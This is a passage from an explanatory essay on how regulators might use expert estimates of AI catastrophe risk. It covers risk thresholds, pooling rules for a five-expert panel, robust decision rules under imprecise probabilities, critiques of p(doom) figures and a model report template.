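Limits on large accidents are often much stricter. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, from 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths to 1 in a billion for 1,000. Extending that formula to 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity, would give a limit of roughly 1 in 10²¹ a year. No expert panel could show that a training run meets that limit, so a regulator can't simply copy this rule for AI.

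If the limit is less extreme, whether the panel passes can depend on how the analyst pools its answers:

| Rule | Pooled hazard | Limit of 5% | Limit of 0.5% | Limit of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 12.2% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Linear pool without the highest and lowest answers | 3.7% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Log-odds pool | 1.0% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Median | 1% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
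| Log-odds pool, extremized by 1.5 | 0.1% | Passes | Passes | Fails |

At a limit of 0.01%, the panel fails under every rule, so the regulator needn't settle the argument about pooling.

Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. A company that can choose the pooling rule after seeing the experts' answers can get a lower estimate without influencing the experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) removes some of this freedom by specifying in advance that its safety goals refer to the mean of the probability distribution (NRC, 1999).

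A threshold should also specify which dangers it covers. US regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three. An AI regulator who divided catastrophe into three kinds and allowed 5% for each would accept a total risk of almost 15%.

For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, because risk estimates are too unreliable. They want companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, with a larger margin of safety for severe and irreversible harms.

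Companies have made little progress towards such limits. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of 12 companies, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that many developers judge only how much a model increases risk over some baseline, and that their baselines differ. If each company compares itself with its competitors, the total risk can keep rising while every company reports only a small increase.

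In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* by Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), the 166 expert participants generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating AI risks are lacking and that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a threshold. They also generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to convert companies' different thresholds into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the expected number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They use illustrative values for cyberattacks and consider the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical limit. If they are right, the evidence on loss of control over AI is even less likely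 to support a precise number.

### Ranges, worst cases and robust choices

Some people would rather not reduce the panel's estimates to one probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who would bet on an event at odds implying a probability of 1%, and against it at odds implying 10%, but wouldn't bet either way at the odds in between. Decision theorists call such a range an imprecise probability. The panel's estimates range from 0.01% to 50%.

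A range needs its own decision rule. Suppose the regulator can also approve the run with safeguards that cost 0.5 units and reduce the hazard tenfold. The expected payoffs are:

| Option | If 0.01% is right | If 0.1% is right | If 1% is right | If 10% is right | If 50% is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −1.00 | −9.00 | −1.44 |
| Approve with safeguards | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0.26 |
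| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a worst-case rule, the regulator chooses the option whose lowest payoff is highest, which here means refusing the run. Under minimax regret, the regulator compares each option with the best one available under each expert's figure, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 9 for approving, 1 for refusing and 0.5 for approving with safeguards, so the regulator would approve with safeguards, as they would using the average. A regulator who treated the log-odds pool of 1.0% as the true hazard would approve the run without safeguards.

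Approving with safeguards is a robust choice because it is never far from the best option, whichever expert is right, although it is the best only if the hazard is 10%. Looking for such an option is often more productive than arguing about the pooling rule, but there may not be one. If the safeguards only halved the hazard, approving with them would have an average payoff of −0.72, and the regulator would again have to choose between approval without safeguards and refusal.

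The worst-case rule uses only the highest answer, so one careless expert can decide the outcome. The rule is also hard to update with evidence. If the regulator treats the five hazards as separate possibilities without weights, 50% stays in the range after any number of safe runs, because safe runs change only the weights. To remove the 50% answer once the record makes it implausible, the regulator needs a rule for when to drop an expert, which is a crude form of weighting.

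### The case against using the numbers

After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post that drew more than 110 million views, Axios reported that p(doom) had become a pressing question for lawmakers and investors. Some critics think lawmakers should ignore p(doom) estimates.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability only with data on similar events, a reliable theory or a record of accurate forecasts. Scientists can justify a probability for asteroid impacts because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate the effects of a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are no similar events and no adequate theory for extinction caused by AI, and that success in forecasting elections wouldn't show skill at forecasting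 extinction.

They also calculate how long a forecaster could exaggerate small risks unnoticed. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score, to distinguish a forecaster who always gives the true probability from one who gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that.

Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly on grounds of legitimacy. A government that restricts people owes them reasons, and a guess by someone they have no cause to trust isn't a reason. The two therefore reject restrictions on AI development and favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones or economic effects, which people can check.

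Shendruk similarly argues that a famous expert's figure rests on reputation instead of data. Shendruk also thinks talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening, and cites a database of more than 1,600 AI incidents. Those incidents are a reason to spend time and money on current harms, whatever the risk of extinction.

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting company Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader added that a policy should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

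A regulator who approves a training run without using a probability is still acting as if its hazard were low enough. If they think a catastrophe would be 19 times as bad as a safe run is good, approving the run makes sense only if its hazard is below 5%.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection about legitimacy, since showing that a decision implies a probability doesn't justify that probability to the people the decision affects. But the regulator can publish the break-even figure and its reasons for thinking the hazard is above or below it. Critics can then dispute the evidence or the 19-to-1 ratio without accepting anybody's p(doom). The regulator also needs less evidence, because it only has to defend a claim that the hazard is above 5% or below it.

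### What to report

An analyst's report should let a reader with a different limit, or a different view of the experts, reach their own decision. It should therefore include the experts' individual answers, a second pooling rule and the assumption about how the hazard carries over from run to run. The analyst should choose the main rule before seeing the answers and say why it suits the panel. For the panel of five, the report might look like this:

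| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to license the next scale-up, and whether to license ten in advance |
| Event | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years |
| Horizon and conditions | One scale-up, then ten; current safeguards and no new regulation |
| Panel | Five experts who answered separately; how the analyst chose them, the date and any shared sources |
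| Individual answers | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% per scale-up |
| Main rule | Linear pool with equal weights, because the experts hold rival theories |
| Mean | 12.2% |
| Median | 1% |
| Range | 0.01% to 50%, which shows disagreement between experts and not each expert's own uncertainty |
| Dependence assumption | The same unknown hazard in all ten scale-ups, giving 35% over the series; a new draw for each would give 73% |
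| Result under a second rule | Log-odds pool: 1.0% for one scale-up, or about 3% after allowing for uncertainty in the pool; 10% and 19% over ten |
| Break-even hazard | 5% for one scale-up, if a catastrophe is 19 times as bad as a safe run is good |
| Effect on the decision | Refuse the next scale-up under the main rule and approve it under the second; an evaluation that misses fewer than a quarter of dangerous cases could be worth paying for |
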